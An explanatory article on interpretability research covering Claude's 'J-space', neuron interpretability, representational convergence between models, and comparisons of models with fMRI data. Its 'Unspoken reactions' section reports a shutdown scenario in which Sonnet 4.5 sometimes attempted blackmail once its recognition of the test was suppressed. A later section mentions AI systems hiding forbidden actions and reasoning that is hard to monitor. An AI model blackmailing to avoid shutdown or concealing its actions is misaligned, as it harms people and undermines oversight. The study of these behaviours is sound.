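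Human conscious access also seems to be all-or-none. When a stimulus is just strong enough to notice, activity either spreads widely through the brain about a quarter of a second later or dies away. Dehaene and Naccache asked whether something similar happens in Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the representations of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcome this result but say that all-or-none entry "remains to be fully demonstrated". In people, items also compete for a place in the workspace. Holding a concept in mind made Claude worse at arithmetic, but only moderately.

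The theory also predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space is spread over the same units that carry everything else. Claude has no body to give it a location or signals of pain and pleasure. It has no lasting episodic memory, because a conversation doesn't change its parameters. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether the J-space involves subjective experience.

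One follow-up experiment found a more specific likeness. The researchers gave the model a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower, then asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex holds back an automatic response.

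Their commentary is not an independent check, because they wrote it over several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and suggested some of the experiments. They also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the first draft. Anthropic has released its code and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can test the method.

In work they describe as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the original lens gave equal weight to every token position, including some that added a lot of noise. Their revised lens, which works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that give poor readings, finds the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. This suggests that the original lens missed part of the model's workspace, so estimates of what the J-space contains may change.

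### Unspoken reactions

The J-lens can also reveal reactions that the model doesn't write down. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive plans to shut the assistant down and is having an affair. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake", the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

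So part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But in most of the altered runs it still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong. We learn more about what the model pursues from the intervention than from the list of words. A model might represent "leverage" because the emails describe an opportunity for blackmail, even if it doesn't intend to blackmail anyone.

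Training the model to act as an assistant seems to change what appears in the J-space. If a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the finished model represents "dangerous" while still reading the message, whereas the model before that training represents words such as "pain". The finished model also often represents "damn" after being told not to think about something. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model noticing its own failure, but they haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear, and the instruction alone might cause it.

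They also warn that misconduct may bypass the J-space if the model has practised it enough, in which case a clean reading from the lens would not guarantee good intentions.

### How far to trust a feature

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper from December 2025, reports that researchers can obtain plausible explanations even from untrained networks. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity. They had made so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance.

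An untrained network is therefore a useful control. If a method finds equally convincing concepts there, the concepts probably come from the method or from the person labelling the results. This problem is most likely with features that researchers have labelled only by reading the texts that activate them. It is much less likely with the Spanish-to-French result, because an untrained network can't name a language.

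Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to label. Superposition was first suggested by a circuit in an image model, where a feature for cars appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who thinks researchers can read neurons directly, now says that no later part of the network uses that combination and that no one has published a second example. After some ordinary improvements to the same model's design, Cammarata found at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

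If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a model directly and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces. But a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, while the recent estimate for Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%. Cammarata attributes the increase to newer models and better tools, but acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing.

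The "do it yourself" neuron makes sense if you know its history, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its functions unrelated. If "related" is defined loosely enough, almost any neuron has one function. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes the work as controversial. The article also reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

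The J-space research offers some evidence against treating neurons as the basic units. J-lens patterns are spread over many units, and in the middle layers the next MLP amplified them about ten times as much as random patterns. It hardly amplified the outputs of single neurons. The comparison somewhat favors J-lens patterns, because the lens selects patterns that affect later layers. These patterns may matter more than single neurons to what the model does next, but the result doesn't show that neurons are hard to understand.

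### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models, partly to get clearer evidence of progress. It can be hard to tell how much closer a partial circuit diagram brings anyone to a safe model. Nanda and colleagues now want to work directly on problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well, choosing those that suit their skills and measuring their success on test tasks.

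Anthropic's reasons are more urgent. Lindsey explains that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what led to this. Some newer tools already help with this work. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method, which describes activations in sentences, to find cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

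Developers have often read a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the ablation experiments, Sonnet 4.5 depended less on its J-space when it could write out its reasoning. A model that writes less may have to do more of its reasoning in the J-space, which researchers can partly read, or in processing that the lens doesn't capture.

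## How model representations compare with one another and with the brain

Most of the evidence so far comes from Claude models, examined one at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features in English, French and Chinese, but another company's model might have quite different concepts. If separately trained models and brains all represent things in similar ways, the shared concepts probably come from something more general than one company's methods.

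Researchers compare two models by checking whether they treat the same items as similar. If one model represents dogs as closer to cats than to jellyfish, for example, they check whether the other does too. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University calls this "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Researchers use this method because they can't compare the models number by number, as the thousandth activation in one needn't correspond to the thousandth in the other. The degree to which two systems agree on which items are similar or different is called their representational alignment.

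### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should form a similar representation of the reality behind them.

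Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' representations might become more alike. Most representations that suit one task fail at another, so fewer are available to a model that must do many tasks. Larger models are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Finally, neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size, which would stop large models from using their extra capacity to form different representations.

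They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Suppose a model learns by judging whether two items occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to items a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) · P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. In this world, two captions occur together exactly as often as the two matching pictures, so a model of the captions and a model of the pictures should learn the same similarities.

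Real captions can't fully convey some sights, such as a total solar eclipse, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are hard to photograph. But the argument does seem to work for colours. Models trained only on text arrange colour words much as human perception arranges the colours, and Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs. A model can therefore group colours by similarity much as people do without ever having seen a colour.

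In their main experiment, the researchers gave captioned pictures from Wikipedia to two groups of models. According to Quanta Magazine, five vision models received the pictures and 11 language models received the captions. For each item, the researchers found its k nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the two models had in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all n items:

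score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models. If k is 3 and the item is a dog, the vision model's nearest pictures might be of a wolf, a fox and a cat, while the language model's nearest captions describe a cat, a fox and a postman. The two sets share the fox and the cat, so this item scores 2/3, or about 0.67. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.03 for three neighbours among 100 items.

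The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, which is like sharing one or two of ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He points out that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most of what we see is hard to put into words, which is why people visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. One of the paper's tests partly supports this objection. Alignment rose when the researchers used more detailed captions, so it depends on how much information the two inputs share. Phillip Isola, the senior author, replies that science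 looks for universals and that differences between models explain less. That may justify studying the similarities, but it doesn't establish how large they are.

### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities between items in two models at once and gives a score from 0 to 1. Its chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in the representations and n is the number of items. Wider models can therefore look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives deeper models more chances to match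 by luck, since two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs of layers to compare, while two 10-layer models have 100.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold c that scores rarely exceed by chance. A real score s becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if it is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this calibration, CKA and other global measures largely stopped rising with model size, but the neighbour score still rose. The distances between neighbours did not converge in the same way. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, and name this narrower hypothesis after Plato's student Aristotle.

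*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The researchers therefore devised a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the items in each model into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that the two trees share. After calibration, this measure also generally rose with model size. When the researchers required the distances to match as well, both local and global agreement weakened and the trends flattened.

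Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute both results. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the links shared by two trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. They also show that calibration can remove a global trend. The chance level of a best match depends on the layers searched, so the correction can subtract more from some models than others. For the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, which made the larger models look less aligned. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after calibration.

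It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging globally. The evidence about neighbours is stronger, though another team reported that the neighbour score collapses on larger sets of items. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the test getting harder, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set.

### Untrained models and alien text

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. As a control, they also tested 14 of these models with random parameters. The untrained versions were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612, and a neighbour score of 0.592 compared with 0.435. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared design.

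This is a problem for the Platonic hypothesis, but it doesn't explain the results for pictures and captions. Two untrained language models receive the same text, and passages that share words may stay similar even after random processing, whereas a picture and its caption have no such overlap.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. They then divided each model's layers at the point where its activations could first be used to predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models read problems in similar ways but solve them differently. That may be right, but another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems to depend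 heavily on how they divided the layers.

Even strong convergence wouldn't show that models are human-like in particular. If the Platonic hypothesis is correct, the model trained on an alien civilisation's text in *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* might have concepts that resemble both the aliens' and those of our own language models, because the aliens would also write about stars, liquids and numbers. The post asks whether a model trained on both human and alien text could translate between them without having seen any translations. If the hypothesis is correct, it might be able to, by matching the structure of the two languages. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found a way to translate one language model's internal representations of sentences into another's.

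But if aliens would have the same concepts, we learn more about the world than about human minds by finding those concepts in a model. Researchers looking for something specifically human would do better to study how models represent concepts like embarrassment or marriage, which aliens might not have.

### Predicting brain activity

The J-space research compared Claude with a theory of the brain, but many other studies compare models with recordings. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies, of which 22 used an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. The usual procedure is:

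1. People read or listen to a text in the scanner, and researchers give the same text to a language model.
2. The researchers take the activations from one layer and line them up with the scans. The blood-flow response peaks about six seconds after a word, so the predictors for each scan also include earlier words.
3. For each voxel, they choose weights w that predict its activity y from the activations X by minimising ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². The second term penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise.
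4. They use the weights to predict activity for text they had held back, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings. This is the brain score.

Even a perfect model would not score 1, because the recordings are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score possible given the noise, for instance by testing how well one person's recordings predict another's. If the ceiling for a voxel is 0.4 and a model scores 0.3, the model has reached 75% of the ceiling. By this method, a model at 100% predicts a person's brain activity about as well as another person's recordings do, but it might not capture everything the brain is doing.

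Martin Schrimpf and colleagues helped popularize this approach with *The neural architecture of language* (2021), which took the success of language models as support for the theory that the brain also works by prediction. Later studies often found that better models predict brain activity more accurately and that a model's middle layers predict it best. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) reports both patterns in 14 models.

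But larger models also give the regression more numbers to use. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study that controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. The reviewers still conclude that the literature supports the Platonic hypothesis, but this control seems to deserve more weight than they give it.

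Activations also contain information that has little to do with meaning. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed existing fMRI data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and argued that simple variables such as sentence length and word position explain much of the models' success in predicting brain activity. If activity in a voxel rises over the course of a sentence, a language model can help predict it by keeping track of word position, as could a simple counter.

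Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, argue that unreliable methods can also produce a false match. One risk arises when researchers split sentences from the same passage between the training and test sets. These sentences share a topic, and the slow fMRI signal carries over from one to the next, so the regression can score well without having learned anything general about language.

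Early studies also found, oddly, that models predicted activity in both halves of the brain about equally well, although language depends mainly on the left half in most people. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* (2026) reports that a difference in how well models predict the two halves emerges as the models become competent in the formal aspects of language. Sentence length alone would not easily explain this change.

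### What the match consists of

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, held back entire passages to avoid the problem with shared topics. They wanted to know whether individual units in a model match the brain, or only the overall arrangement of its representations. One can rotate a representation, so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, without changing the distance between any two items. The neighbour score and CKA would stay the same. But if the original units mean something individually, rotation should make them match the brain less well.

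The researchers used 12 language models and brain recordings of nine people reading 627 sentences across two experiments. For each voxel, they found the single model unit that matched it best, then tested the match on held-out passages. A random rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

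The effect is consistent but small. Even a correlation of 0.07 accounts for only about half a percent of the variance. In every model, rotations chosen to improve the match did better than the original units. These results give some support to Cammarata's view that individual neurons are worth studying, although de Varda and colleagues examined the activations passed between layers, not the neurons inside MLPs. A unit can also match a voxel without having one clear meaning.

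Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. They added a component trained to predict brain recordings and adjusted the rest of the model to make those predictions worse. For comparison, they trained other versions the same way on shuffled recordings, which no longer matched the text.

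On more than 200 language tests, the brain-misaligned models did significantly worse overall than the comparison models. But for GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings, and the results with the other set were inconsistent. The average differences in separate areas, such as syntax and semantics, were also not significant.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but there is a simpler explanation. Brain activity may depend on whether a word is a noun or names an animal, for example, and a model needs the same information for language tests. Training that removes whatever helps to predict brain activity will also remove some of this information. The experiment suggests that brains and models share useful information, but they might use it in different ways.

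Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, tried to identify this information. They used recordings of seven people listening to stories, and predicted them from the activations of LLaMA2-7B and from ratings of each word in context on 65 properties of meaning, such as "face", "path" and "fearful". If r² is the share of variance that a regression predicts, the part that the model and the ratings have in common is

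shared = r²(model) + r²(ratings) − r²(both together)

This gave 0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 = 0.028, about 71% of what the model predicted by itself. The ten most concrete properties had more in common with the model than the ten most abstract ones did.

This suggests that much of the match concerns meaning, but the model predicted less than 4% of the variance to begin with. The ratings came from other language models, including two from the same family as LLaMA2-7B, although the ratings agreed fairly well with human judgements. The researchers also summed the ratings of all the words in each scan, so the totals partly reflect how many words the speaker said.

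*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined brain responses that language models predict poorly. These mostly involved social and emotional intelligence or physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on these subjects improved its predictions. GPT-2 XL is old, and newer models may not have the same gaps. The brain recordings also covered only stories. Still, social and emotional understanding is where one might look for something specifically human.

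### Why prediction doesn't show the same procedure

A language model's representations could predict brain activity even if the model and the brain compute differently. For example, a schoolchild adding 36 and 59 on paper carries the one and Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't, but both represent the two numbers and the answer, 95. If researchers scanned the child and recorded the model's activations over many such sums, a regression could use the model's representation of the answer to predict activity in the child's brain. The regression needs only some information that both systems represent, and researchers choose its weights to fit the recordings.

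fMRI also blurs the steps together. In one set of recordings that Merlin and Toneva used, people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* with each word on the screen for half a second, while the scanner took one image every two seconds. Each image therefore spans four words, so it can't show the order of the steps by which the brain understands any one of them.

*Linguistics and human brain*, a July 2026 review, likewise argues that correlations with brain activity don't establish a shared mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* adds that researchers who compared networks with the visual system already knew a good deal about the order of its processing stages, so they could check whether a network's layers followed the same order. The stages of language processing are much less clear. In the Dallas example, researchers could test their account by changing the model's activations,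 but none of these brain studies made a comparable change in a person's brain.
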